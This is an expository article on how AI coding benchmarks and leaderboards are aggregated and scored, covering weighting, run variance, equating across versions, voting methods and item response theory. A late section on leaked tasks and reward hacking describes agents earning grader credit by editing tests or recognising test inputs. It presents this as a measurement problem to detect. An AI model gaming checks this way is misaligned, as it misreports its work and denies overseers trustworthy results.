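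Other composites are less stable. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) scores how well language models imitate survey respondents. When only two of its five components count, the ranking has a correlation of 0.50 with the default one. In *LivingArena* (2026), where models question each other, GPT-5.5 ranks first at every weighting of asking and answering, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview drops from second when only answering counts to fifth once asking has a quarter of the weight.

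*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) gives the most useful kind of report. Its composite contains four constants that the developers set by judgement, and they recalculated the ranking under several other rules. The same four models always came top and the same two always came bottom, but the order of the top three depended on the weights.

### COMPASS under every set of weights

COMPASS has only three components and three models, so the effect of the weights can be worked out exactly. No positive weights can put Claude Opus 4 ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so only Gemini and o4-mini-high can come first. Against o4-mini-high, Gemini trails by 1.8 points on correctness and 7.6 on efficiency, and leads by 4.0 on quality. With weights c, e and q that add up to 1, Gemini ranks first if

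4.0q > 1.8c + 7.6e.

If correctness and efficiency share the remaining weight equally, this becomes 4.0q > 4.7(1 − q), so quality needs more than 54% of the weight. Dropping efficiency lowers that threshold to 31%, while dropping correctness instead raises it to 66%.

All possible sets of three weights form a triangle, with a corner for each component. The condition cuts off the part near the quality corner, and its share of the area is

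4.0 / (4.0 + 1.8) × 4.0 / (4.0 + 7.6) = 0.24.

Gemini therefore ranks first in about 24% of all possible weightings. The same calculation works for other formulas. The last column shows how often o4-mini-high falls to third, behind Claude Opus 4, whose quality score is higher.

| Formula | Gemini first | o4-mini-high third |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, original scales | 24% | 0.6% |
| Weighted geometric mean, original scales | 24% | 0.4% |
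| Weighted sum after min–max normalisation | 82% | 19% |
| Weighted sum of z-scores | 83% | 20% |

Replacing the sum with a geometric mean changes almost nothing, while normalising the scores changes the likely winner.

If the three weighted sums are equally plausible and every set of weights is equally likely, Gemini ranks first 63% of the time. With first place coded as 1 and any other result as 0, the total variance is 0.63 × 0.37, or 0.234. Gemini's first-place rates under the three sums are 24%, 82% and 83%. The variance of these rates is 0.076, so normalisation alone accounts for 33% of the total variance. The weights alone account for 44%, and the interaction between normalisation and weights accounts for the remaining 23%.

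These shares depend heavily on which alternatives the designer allows. Few people would give quality 90% of the weight, so a designer might require every component to get at least 20%. Gemini then ranks first in only 2.5% of weightings on the original scales but in all of them after either normalisation. Normalisation accounts for 96% of the variance in this case, so changing the weights within that limit would make little difference.

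The main weakness of uncertainty analysis is that a long list of bad alternatives makes any ranking look fragile. Min–max normalisation over three models is a bad alternative because adding a fourth model can reverse its result. A designer who excludes both normalisations for that reason, and keeps the 20% minimum, can say that o4-mini-high leads in 97.5% of weightings. Publishing the list of alternatives lets readers judge whether the designer left out inconvenient ones.

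### Add the luck of tasks and runs

All of these percentages are calculated as if the published averages were exact. The task-by-task scores that Meaden and colleagues published show how uncertain those averages are. On the composite, o4-mini-high beats Gemini on 24 of the 50 tasks, Gemini wins another 24, and two are ties. o4-mini-high leads by 1.9 points on average because its wins are larger. It wins one task by 46 points, and without that task its average lead falls to 1.0.

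The difference between the two models' scores has a standard deviation of 12.2 points across tasks, so the lead has a standard error of 12.2 / √50, or about 1.7. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 5.3 points. If the tasks were a random sample of similar problems and the formula stayed fixed, o4-mini-high would stay ahead in roughly 86% of new samples.

Four tasks also account for about two thirds of Gemini's advantage on quality. On each of them, o4-mini-high's quality rating is below 50 and Gemini's is above 80. If the quality gap were a third as large and the other gaps stayed the same, the 54% threshold would be much higher.

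More runs would hardly help here, because with 64 solutions per task, the randomness of the models' output adds only about 0.3 points of error to the lead. It would add 2.5 points with a single run, which is more than the lead.

Many coding benchmarks still rely on a single run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and found that the same agent's pass@1 varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the calculations in that paper imply that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs and a one-point improvement about 36. Halving the difference quadruples the runs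 needed because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

*EvoWeb* (2026), which has agents build and update 32 web applications, reports a gap of 0.001 between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both models' scores varied by about 0.025 between runs, so the gap doesn't show which model is better. Its developers acknowledge this and add that three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation.

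The model at the top of a long leaderboard is probably both good and lucky, so its score should drop on new tasks. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates this winner's curse at 1.1 to 1.2 points for SWE-bench Verified. After accounting for sampling error, it places 13 models in the top tier if all tasks are resampled independently, but only 4 if tasks from the same software project vary together. The resampling method hardly affects the winner's curse estimate, but it changes the size of the top tier, so an author who reports tiers should also report the method.

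*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) recommends confidence intervals for ranks rather than scores. One way to calculate them is to test whether each pair of models differs significantly. A model's best rank is then one more than the number of models that significantly beat it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number it significantly beats. In COMPASS, this gives o4-mini-high and Gemini each a rank interval of 1 to 2, and Claude Opus 4 a rank of 3. Score intervals are less useful for comparing models because all models attempt the same tasks. If two models tend to fail the same tasks, their intervals can overlap even when one model is reliably better.

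### Comparing scores over time

People also use leaderboards to track progress, which assumes that a score of 50 means the same thing in May and November. Artificial Analysis has published eight versions of its Coding Agent Index since May 2026. Version 1.0 combined SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the codebase questions of SWE-Atlas-QnA. The table lists the changes to scores since then.

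| Version | Start | Change | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | June | DeepSWE replaces SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA | Tasks |
| 1.2 | July | Codebase questions count only if an answer meets every criterion | Scoring rule |
| 1.3 | July | Refinement of the same rule | Scoring rule |
| 1.4 | August | Terminal-Bench 2.1 with all 89 tasks; zero for cheating | Tasks, scoring rule |
| 1.5 | September | Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 66 harder tasks; new test environments for DeepSWE; Claude Opus 4.5 judges the codebase questions | Tasks, graders |
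| 2.0 | October | FrontierCode 1.1 replaces DeepSWE; GPT-6 Luna judges the codebase questions, with 127 criteria reworded | Tasks, graders |
| 2.1 | November | FrontierCode 2.0 replaces 1.1; corrected tests for Terminal-Bench | Tasks, graders |

Five of the seven updates changed the tasks, and the other two changed only the scoring rule. The codebase questions are the only benchmark that never got new tasks or a replacement, but their scoring rule, judge and wording all changed. An agent's score could therefore change between versions even if the agent stayed the same.

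Developers of school and admissions tests have the same problem, because they need new questions every year. Their solution is test equating, which converts scores on one version into equivalent scores on another. In the simplest design, the same people take both versions. If they average m₁ with a standard deviation of s₁ on the old version, and m₂ with s₂ on the new one, a score of x on the old version corresponds to

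m₂ + (s₂ / s₁) × (x − m₁)

on the new one. Suppose eight models average 50 on an old benchmark, with a standard deviation of 10, and 35 on its replacement, with a standard deviation of 15. A 60 on the old version then corresponds to a 50 on the new one. A chart that simply joined the two series would show a ten-point decline between two equally good models.

When different groups of models take the two versions, the versions need some tasks in common. Suppose last year's models averaged 55 overall and 60 on the common tasks, and this year's average 45 overall and 70 on the common tasks. The new models score 10 points higher on the common tasks but 10 points lower overall, so the new version is roughly 20 points harder. Without common tasks or models that attempted both versions, nobody can separate the change in ability from the change in difficulty. If the common tasks leak into training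 data, the new models score higher on them than their ability warrants, and the conversion between versions exaggerates their progress.

Neither method works if the two versions measure different things. Equating assumes that people would rank in about the same order on both, apart from chance. Replacing bug fixes with harder bug fixes might meet that condition, but replacing them with questions about code probably doesn't.

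A change of grader is easier to handle because old answers can be regraded. For Terminal-Bench 4.1, Artificial Analysis ran the corrected tests on the saved output from version 4.0, so any difference in an attempt's score comes from the grading and not from a new run. The company kept the old score when the new tests couldn't grade an attempt, or when the difference came from random variation between runs of the tests.

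New tasks require new runs, which cost money, and companies often run only the latest models. Raschka (2026) lists 110 language models in an online gallery and records the company's broader Intelligence Index for them. When version 5.0 came out, only 15 of the 110 had a score on it. He keeps scores from the previous version in a separate field because a difference between versions may come from the tasks as well as the models. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, stopped using the index in November 2026 because the company had rescored only the newest models for version 5.0, so Globaia's chart could no longer go back to 2023. It switched to an index from Epoch AI that estimates each benchmark's difficulty using models tested on several benchmarks.

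### Let the components vote

An author who can't defend a common scale could ignore the size of the scores and compare each pair of models by the number of components on which each ranks higher. In COMPASS, o4-mini-high ranks above Gemini on two of the three components, and Gemini ranks above Claude Opus 4 on all three. This method needs no normalisation, but counting the components equally is still a choice of weights.

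A vote that averages the models' ranks instead of counting pairwise wins can let a third model affect how two others compare, as in Welsch's pollution example. Here, o4-mini-high ranks 1, 1 and 3 and Gemini ranks 2, 2 and 1, so the two tie. Without Claude Opus 4, o4-mini-high would rank 1, 1 and 2 and win.

Pairwise majorities avoid that problem but can form a cycle. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in HELM's results for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. When three older models are compared on accuracy, speed and brevity in formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two.

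The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting method can avoid every such problem. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate his theorem with tasks as voters. If there are at least three models and the tasks can rank them in any combination of orders, no method that uses only those rankings can always produce a consistent overall ranking and also meet three conditions:

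- If every task ranks model A above model B, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of A and B depends only on how each task orders those two, not on any third model.
- No single task always decides the result.

Their example has nine tasks and ranks models by how many pairwise comparisons they win. The first two models tie with ten wins each. After a fourth model joins, the second has 19 wins and the first has 16, although no task changed its order of the original three. (Zhang and Hardt give the first model 17, but its wins add up to 16, and the conclusion is the same either way.)

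The theorem doesn't apply to composites that average actual scores, because these use the size of the gaps between scores. With fixed scales, adding a third model can't change the order of the other two. But the designer then has to justify the scales, which voting was supposed to avoid.

Zhang and Hardt also measured how unstable real benchmarks are. Diversity is how much a benchmark's tasks disagree about the ranking, from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for random orders. For benchmarks that average scores, they measured sensitivity by replacing some of the correct answers in each task with random ones. This shrinks the differences between models on that task without changing their expected order. They used an algorithm to search for the share of answers to replace in each task that would change the overall ranking most.

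Across these benchmarks, diversity and sensitivity correlated at 0.96. SuperGLUE, whose language tasks are similar, had a diversity of 0.13, and the worst noise reversed 12% of model pairs. The Open LLM leaderboard, which mixed mathematics, science and common sense, had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst noise reversed 54% of pairs. For benchmarks that rank by wins, Zhang and Hardt added weak models instead of noise, and the correlation was 0.61.

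These are worst cases, and the noise amounts to a change of weights. An algorithm that can leave only about 1% of a task's answers intact can almost remove the task, and many people wouldn't call that an irrelevant change. The relationship is still what the work on composite indicators would predict, since weights matter most when components disagree. A benchmark that covers more of software engineering will therefore tend to have a less stable ranking, but that isn't a reason to cover less.

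Gordienko and colleagues are more optimistic, because real metrics don't produce every possible combination of rankings. For example, if scores on each metric peak at one model size and fall as models get larger or smaller than that, majority voting over an odd number of metrics can't produce a cycle. They tested nearly 200,000 combinations of a subject, a set of models and a set of metrics, and majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.7% of them, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. The rate was 100% with three measures of accuracy, but 80.8% with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Coding composites that mix tests, speed and style are more like the second case.

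One recommended procedure is to publish the majority ranking if it is consistent. If it isn't, authors should check whether one model beats all the others. If none does, they should publish the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a machine-learning repository, the first step was enough for 40 and the second for another 21. For 18 of the remaining 19, the third step gave a shortlist smaller than the full list of models.

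### One number, a profile or a partial order

A partial order ranks one model above another only if it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. It needs no weights, but it leaves many pairs unranked. In COMPASS, it puts Gemini above Claude Opus 4 but can't rank o4-mini-high against either. Claude Opus 4 can't be ranked below o4-mini-high because it is 3.1 points better on quality, even though it is 57.6 points worse on efficiency. With more components, the method soon becomes useless. If two models are equally likely to win each of ten unrelated components, the chance that one of them wins all ten is 0.2%.

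Limits on the weights make a partial order more informative. If people agree that each component of COMPASS deserves at least a quarter of the weight, o4-mini-high beats Gemini and Gemini beats Claude Opus 4 under any weights that meet this limit. They can therefore agree on the ranking even if they disagree about the exact weights.

A profile shows the component scores side by side. Raschka's gallery gives Mistral Large 4 a total of 26.0 on the Intelligence Index, along with 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. The coding score is more useful than the total to someone who wants a coding model.

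Kadam's review goes further and never combines correctness, maintainability, efficiency and security into one score. He uses correctness as a control, because a technique that makes code tidier but breaks it is not an improvement. In his experiments, feeding an analyser's warnings back to the model lowered the pass rate on one benchmark by up to 9.9 points. In an equal-weighted average, a ten-point gain in maintainability would cancel that loss. Across thirteen current models, he also found that maintainability and security improve with general capability but efficiency doesn't, which a combined score can't show.

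His refusal suits a review of what each technique does, but it is harder to apply when someone has to pick one model. People who choose a winner from four columns are still weighting the columns, but without writing the weights down, and Dawes found that people combine measurements worse than simple formulas do. A profile lets every developer advertise the column in which its own model leads. Averaging the columns also reduces random error, by 42% for three independent, equally noisy components.

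The strongest objection to a single score is that it hides how much the result depends on its designers' choices. Publishing the components beside it shows some of that dependence, and publishing a range of ranks shows more. *Tools for Composite Indicators Building* (2005), a report from the European Commission's research centre, warns that how a composite is presented can change the message policymakers take from it. For example, o4-mini-high's result against Gemini can be described as "first with 92.3 points" or as "24 tasks won, 24 lost".

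For a public leaderboard, it makes sense to print the component scores first, then the composite with its version number and the range of ranks. For COMPASS, the entry would put o4-mini-high and Gemini at ranks 1 to 2 and Claude Opus 4 at rank 3. A note would say that, on the original scales with correctness and efficiency weighted equally, Gemini leads when quality has more than 54% of the weight, and Claude Opus 4 passes o4-mini-high only when quality has more than 93%.

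## Estimate ability from the data, and see where the comparison with human testing fails

Most coding composites use weights chosen by their authors. If one ability produces all the results, as in a reflective model, the authors can estimate the weights from the results instead. Item response theory, which exams such as the SAT use, does this for individual tasks. It estimates each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty from the same table of passes and failures.

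### From passes and failures to ability

Put a model's ability θ and a task's difficulty b on the same scale. Chance makes each attempt go a little better or worse than the ability alone would suggest, so the model solves the task if θ plus a random error is greater than b. Suppose the error follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, and its scale is 1/a. The probability of success is then

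P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Psychometricians call this the two-parameter model, because each task has a difficulty b and a slope a. An AI model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The slope is steep when chance plays a small part in the result. If the AI model's ability is one point above the difficulty, it succeeds 62% of the time with a slope of 0.5, 73% with a slope of 1 and 88% with a slope of 2.

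For multiple-choice questions, a third parameter c adds the chance of guessing correctly:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Weak tests could justify the same term in a coding benchmark. If a task's tests accept 10% of wrong programs, even a model that never solves the task correctly will pass about 10% of the time.

To estimate θ in the two-parameter model, multiply the probabilities of everything the model did, using P for each task it solved and 1 − P for each task it failed. This assumes that the results are independent once ability is known. Since P / (1 − P) equals exp(a(θ − b)), the product is

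exp(Σ a_j y_j (θ − b_j)) × Π (1 − P_j),

where y_j is 1 if the model solved task j and 0 if it didn't. The best estimate is the θ that makes this product largest, which happens when

Σ a_j y_j = Σ a_j P_j.

The left side is the number of tasks solved, with each task weighted by its slope. The right side is the weighted number that a model of ability θ is expected to solve. Two models that attempted the same tasks and have the same weighted total therefore get the same ability estimate.

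Suppose two models attempt three tasks:

| Task | Difficulty | Slope | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | solved | solved |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | solved | failed |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | failed | solved |

Models A and B each solve two tasks, but A's weighted total is 3 and B's is 1.5. Their estimated abilities are 1.21 and −0.34. B ranks lower even though it solved the hardest task, because chance plays a large part in that task. With equal slopes, the two would tie. The standard errors are 1.5 and 0.9, so three tasks are too few to rank real models.

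In practice, researchers estimate the slopes too. A task gets a steep slope when the models that solve it also tend to solve the others, and a slope near zero when its results are unrelated to the rest. Principal components analysis sets weights by the same logic, which is why the quality score in COMPASS got only 8%.

Difficulty affects the ranking only when models attempt different tasks. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one has a difficulty of 2, both with a slope of 1. A model with an ability of 1 takes only the easy benchmark and scores 73%. A better model, with an ability of 2, takes both and scores 88% and 50%, an average of 69%. A plain average ranks the weaker model first, while item response theory corrects for the harder tasks. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) reports simulations in which simple averages fail substantially when many results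 are missing and tasks differ in difficulty, but it leaves testing on real data to future work.

### Capability indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same formula with whole benchmarks in place of tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. They fitted this to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fill only about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models that took several benchmarks link the rest together, so the method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

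The zero of the scale is arbitrary, as with Elo ratings. The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every capability and difficulty and halving the slopes changes no prediction. In the current version, Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Every other model gets an estimate and a 90% credible interval relative to these two.

A benchmark's slope affects how much its expected score rises with capability. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Raising capability from 140 to 150 increases the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

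Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes "difficulty-based task weighting", but difficulty alone does not determine the weights. Ho and colleagues fitted the index by minimising squared prediction errors. In such a fit, a benchmark's influence on a model's estimated ability is proportional to α × P × (1 − P), where α is the benchmark's slope and P is the model's expected score. A benchmark on which the model should score 95% has about a fifth of the influence it would have at 50%, so it loses influence as models master it. The current version assumes that scores near 0 and 100% are less noisy, which roughly cancels this effect. A benchmark's weight then depends mainly on its slope divided by the variance of its noise.

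The general index can mislead someone choosing a coding model. Ho and colleagues found that it predicted too low a score on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A second analysis they cite, on almost the same data, found one dimension of general capability and another that its author called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes separate indices that the institute publishes for software engineering and mathematics. The software engineering index is better suited to choosing a coding model.

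Artificial Analysis has a similar product, the Progress Index, which uses item response theory to put models released years apart on one scale. Scores from different versions of the company's Intelligence Index can't be compared in this way.

### An item response study of coding agents

*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) describes item response theory as underexplored for software engineering agents, whose task-by-task results are sparse. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent application of the method to coding. It uses public results from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, a benchmark on making programs faster.

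They split an agent's ability into a part for the language model, θ_m, and a part for the scaffold, θ_s, which is the software that gives the model tools and instructions. The probability that the agent solves a task is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_m + θ_s − b))).

A scaffold that adds 0.5 to the ability raises a 50% chance of success to 62% and a 90% chance to 94%. Although all slopes are equal in this version, agents don't always rank by how many tasks they solve, because an agent's estimated ability also depends on the results of other agents with the same language model or scaffold. The split is useful because it connects leaderboards, which rarely include the same agent but often share a language model or a scaffold.

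Ge and colleagues tested the split by predicting the results of combinations they had left out of the data. They report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Each task's average solve rate | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Language model plus scaffold | 0.930 | 0.923 |
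| Item response model fitted to all results, including the ones left out | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The split gives predictions almost as good as those from estimating a separate ability for every agent. But the high values don't prove that coding agents differ in only one ability. Tasks vary so much in difficulty that their solve rates alone, with no information about the agent, give about 0.85. Ge and colleagues didn't test whether a second ability would improve the predictions.

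The method can also save money, since a full run on SWE-bench Verified used to cost $350 to $500. In adaptive testing, the software picks tasks that the agent has about an even chance of solving, because they reveal the most about its ability. For 30 new combinations, the sum of the two known abilities missed the full-benchmark estimate by 0.79 on average before any testing. That error is still large enough to make a 50% chance of success look like 69%, but testing on random tasks took about ten attempts to do as well. After about 40 tasks, all the methods performed alike.

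Predictions for a benchmark that no agent has attempted are much worse. Ge and colleagues estimated task difficulty from the task description, the tests and the reference solution. The best AUC was 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, compared with about 0.91 for a model fitted to the actual results.

### What thousands of open models have in common

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies how benchmark results relate to one another, using 4,287 submissions to a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a general ranking of openly available models. The leaderboard's six benchmarks test instruction following, mathematics, expert-level science, broad knowledge and two kinds of reasoning, but not coding. The results show what a careful analysis can reveal, but the percentages may be quite different for coding benchmarks.

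The six benchmarks have about 20,700 questions, too many to fit at once, so Hardy and colleagues drew 400 random sets of questions and compared six structures on each. The table gives the median results. CFI measures how much better a structure reproduces the correlations between questions than a model that assumes the questions are unrelated, and 0.95 is the usual standard for a good fit. SRMR is the typical gap between predicted and observed correlations, and should be at most 0.08. The AUC is calculated on answers left out of the fit.

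| Structure | Assumption | CFI | SRMR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | one ability per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| General factor | one ability for everything | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Hierarchical | a general ability affects one ability per benchmark | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Correlated factors | one ability per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
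| Bifactor | a general ability plus an unrelated one per benchmark | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| Correlated bifactor | the same, but the benchmark abilities can correlate | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.58 |

Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure. The correlated version reproduces the correlations better but predicts new answers hardly better than guessing, which suggests that it fits noise. The bifactor structure itself fits poorly, since neither its CFI (0.80, or 0.84 in a pooled analysis) nor its SRMR meets the standard. Hardy and colleagues point out that these standards come from studies with a few hundred people and fewer than 30 questions, which is a fair reason not to apply them mechanically. But the AUC gives the bifactor structure little extra support, because independent factors predict almost as well.

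Some correlations between questions remain even after the analysis accounts for the general and benchmark abilities. This violates the assumption that results are independent once ability is known, and it usually makes ability estimates look more precise than they are. If ten tasks have leftover correlations of 0.3, they carry about as much information as 2.7 independent tasks (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3)). Benchmark labels don't explain the pattern of correlations well. When the researchers shuffled which question belonged to which benchmark, the pooled CFI of the bifactor structure fell by only 0.05.

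In a separate analysis, they divided the variation in benchmark scores by source. Differences between benchmarks account for 43%, the contributor who submitted the model for 8.6%, its architecture for 4.2% and the type of tuning for 1.9%. The rest comes from combinations of these and from noise. A benchmark's overall difficulty doesn't affect the ranking of models that were all tested on it. Without the differences between benchmarks, the contributor accounts for about 15% of the variation. This share isn't simply error, since contributors may differ in their training data, methods or computing power, but it makes a ranking of submissions a poor guide to which architecture is best.

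Hardy and colleagues also asked how reliably scores rise with model size. For raw scores, they let the trend β differ between architectures, benchmarks, contributors and types of tuning, and calculated

reliability = β² / (β² + variance of the separate trends).

The result is 0.53, so the average trend is only slightly larger than the typical deviation from it. If the deviations followed a normal distribution, about one combination in seven would get worse as models grew. The reliability of the size trend is 0.97 for the general factor.

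These two numbers aren't directly exchangeable, according to a footnote in the paper, so they don't show that the statistical treatment nearly doubled the reliability. The first includes differences between benchmarks, which cause 30% of the instability. The second measures how stable the size trend is across random sets of questions, after controls for contributor and tuning, and applies only to what the benchmarks share. For the six benchmark abilities, the reliability of the size trend is between 0.05 and 0.57.

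Ranking models by the general factor instead of the published average leaves the broad order intact (rank correlation 0.86), but of the roughly 43 models in the top 1%, only one stays there, although about 90% remain in the top tenth. Hardy and colleagues attribute the changes to noise in the leaderboard, but some must come from a difference in what the two scores measure. Skill at following instructions counts in its own right in the published average, but counts toward the general factor only to the extent that it correlates with the other skills.

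### Is the general factor an ability?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which Spearman attributed to general intelligence. AI models show the same pattern, but researchers know some of the causes, such as the number of parameters and the amount of training data, so a general factor for models might measure little more than the size of the model and its training data.

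*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* tests this on 4,395 models from the same leaderboard, using 19 groups of reasoning tasks. In a standard factor analysis, one dominant factor accounts for 72% of the shared variation, and model size explains about 47% of the differences between models on that factor. When the thesis adds size to the analysis and converts the scores to a logistic scale, two large factors replace the dominant one, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variation.

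The thesis attributes this to the treatment of model size. But a version that uses the logistic scale and omits size gives nearly the same split, 41% and 37%, so the change of scale probably broke up the factor. The new analysis also has a lower average error when predicting left-out tasks, 1.16 against 1.47, but the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.64).

In a simpler and more informative calculation in the thesis, the average correlation between task groups is 0.64, and it falls to 0.48 once the effect of size is removed from the scores. Models therefore share something beyond size, perhaps better data or training. Factor analysis can still summarize which results go together, but researchers should control for known causes such as size before they call what remains an ability. The bifactor structure needs extra caution because it tends to overstate the general factor in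 human data, and nobody has checked whether the same happens with AI models.

### Models are not a population

*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026) warns that AI benchmark data often violate the usual assumptions of these methods. One assumption is that test-takers are separate individuals, but many of the 4,287 leaderboard entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Suppose 4,000 entries consist of 100 families with 40 variants each, and results within a family correlate at 0.9. They carry about as much information as 111 unrelated models (4,000 / (1 + 39 × 0.9)). An analyst who treats them as 4,000 individuals will report standard errors about six times too small. If families differ in size, the largest will also dominate the estimated slopes.

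This problem needs to be corrected. Hardy and colleagues do this by adding an effect for each contributor, and an analyst could also keep only one model per family.

Scores that describe a position within a population lose their meaning for AI models. An IQ of 130 puts a person in the top 2 or 3% of the population, but a score of 130 on Epoch AI's index means only that a model is about as capable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ranking above 90% of models depends on which models people chose to build and submit, and a developer can change that percentage by uploading more variants.

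### Training towards the test

Schools coach pupils for exams, but AI developers can build thousands of practice tasks in a benchmark's format and train a model on them. The benchmark's tasks then become easier for that model than for others of the same ability, which can push its score well above what an item response model predicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored well above the prediction on SWE-bench Verified, but a model can also do so because its developer has made it better at programming. Ho and colleagues treat such a score only as weak evidence of specialisation.

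Testing the model on new tasks of the same kind can distinguish between the two explanations. If extra training multiplies the model's odds of success by three on the old benchmark but by only 1.2 on new tasks, most of the gain on the old benchmark comes from familiarity with it.

If all developers train for a benchmark to the same degree, an item response model can't separate the effect from a real gain in ability. The formula contains only the difference between ability and difficulty, so the results are the same whether tasks become one point easier for everyone or every model becomes one point more able. If the analyst holds the difficulties fixed, the change appears as progress. Analysts can fix this with a supply of unseen tasks, but not by reanalyzing the old results.

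Developers can also choose which results to publish. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* cites a 2025 finding that selective reporting of commercial models distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. A student who sits an exam several times and reports only the best mark gains the same advantage, which is why exam boards keep their own records.

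### Leaked tasks and reward hacking

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's tasks or solutions are in a model's training data. One way exam boards detect leaked questions is to look for people who answer hard questions correctly but miss easier ones, and this works for AI models too. A model with an ability of 0 has about a 1% chance of solving a task with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1.5. If it solves eight out of 20 such tasks while failing easier ones, its training data probably included the solutions.

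The check for leaks fails when every model has seen the same tasks, which is likely for tasks from public software projects, because those tasks then just look easy. A leak can even increase a task's weight. If newer models are both more capable and more likely to have seen the solution, models that solve the leaked task also tend to solve other tasks, which gives the leaked task a steep slope and so more weight. The check can therefore find isolated leaks, but fixing widespread ones again requires new tasks.

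Reward hacking means getting credit from the grader without doing the task, for example by changing the tests or writing a program that recognises the test inputs. People taking exams can also cheat, but they can rarely change how their answers are marked. Ge and colleagues cite an estimate that flaws in tasks and grading distort measurements of agents' performance by up to 100% on widely used benchmarks. Such flaws also make reward hacking easier.

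Hardy and colleagues show how a shared trick would appear in the data. Suppose an unmeasured tendency z, with variance σ², helps a model on tasks 1 and 2 by amounts k₁ and k₂. An analysis that omits z leaves an unexplained covariance of

k₁ × k₂ × σ²

between those two tasks. Groups of tasks with such leftovers deserve inspection, though a shared topic or answer format produces them too. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends factor analysis of individual tasks for similar reasons, as a way to detect contamination and formatting effects. It requires benchmark developers to publish every result and not just the average.

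A trick leaves this trace only if it works on some tasks and not others. An agent that can always edit the tests will do well everywhere, and the psychometric analysis will give it a high estimate of general ability. That estimate is meaningless because a pass no longer indicates that the agent solved the task. Someone has to inspect what the agents did and correct the results before any analysis can help.

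### The software around the model

Exam boards give everyone the same time, paper and instructions, so differences in scores come from the candidates. Coding results depend on the scaffold as well as the language model. Some of the scores in Epoch AI's original data came from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models, so differences between those scores mix the effects of the scaffold and the model.

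The split by Ge and colleagues fixes this, as long as models and scaffolds appear in varied combinations. If a company's scaffold runs only the company's own model, the sum of the two abilities can be estimated from the data, but not each ability separately. The split also assumes that a scaffold helps every model equally, and Ge and colleagues warn that this may stop being true as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds. If it does, a language model's ability no longer has a single value, and it makes more sense to rank combinations of model and scaffold, as Artificial Analysis does in its Coding Agent Index.

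### Does the same score mean the same ability?

A test has measurement invariance if test-takers with equal ability have the same chance of success on each task, whichever group they belong to. Suppose a task has a difficulty of 0 for one developer's models and 1 for another's, perhaps because of the required output format. Two models with an ability of 0.5, one from each developer, then have a 62% and a 38% chance of success. If many tasks are easier for the first developer's models in this way, its model will tend to get a higher total score even though the two are equally able.

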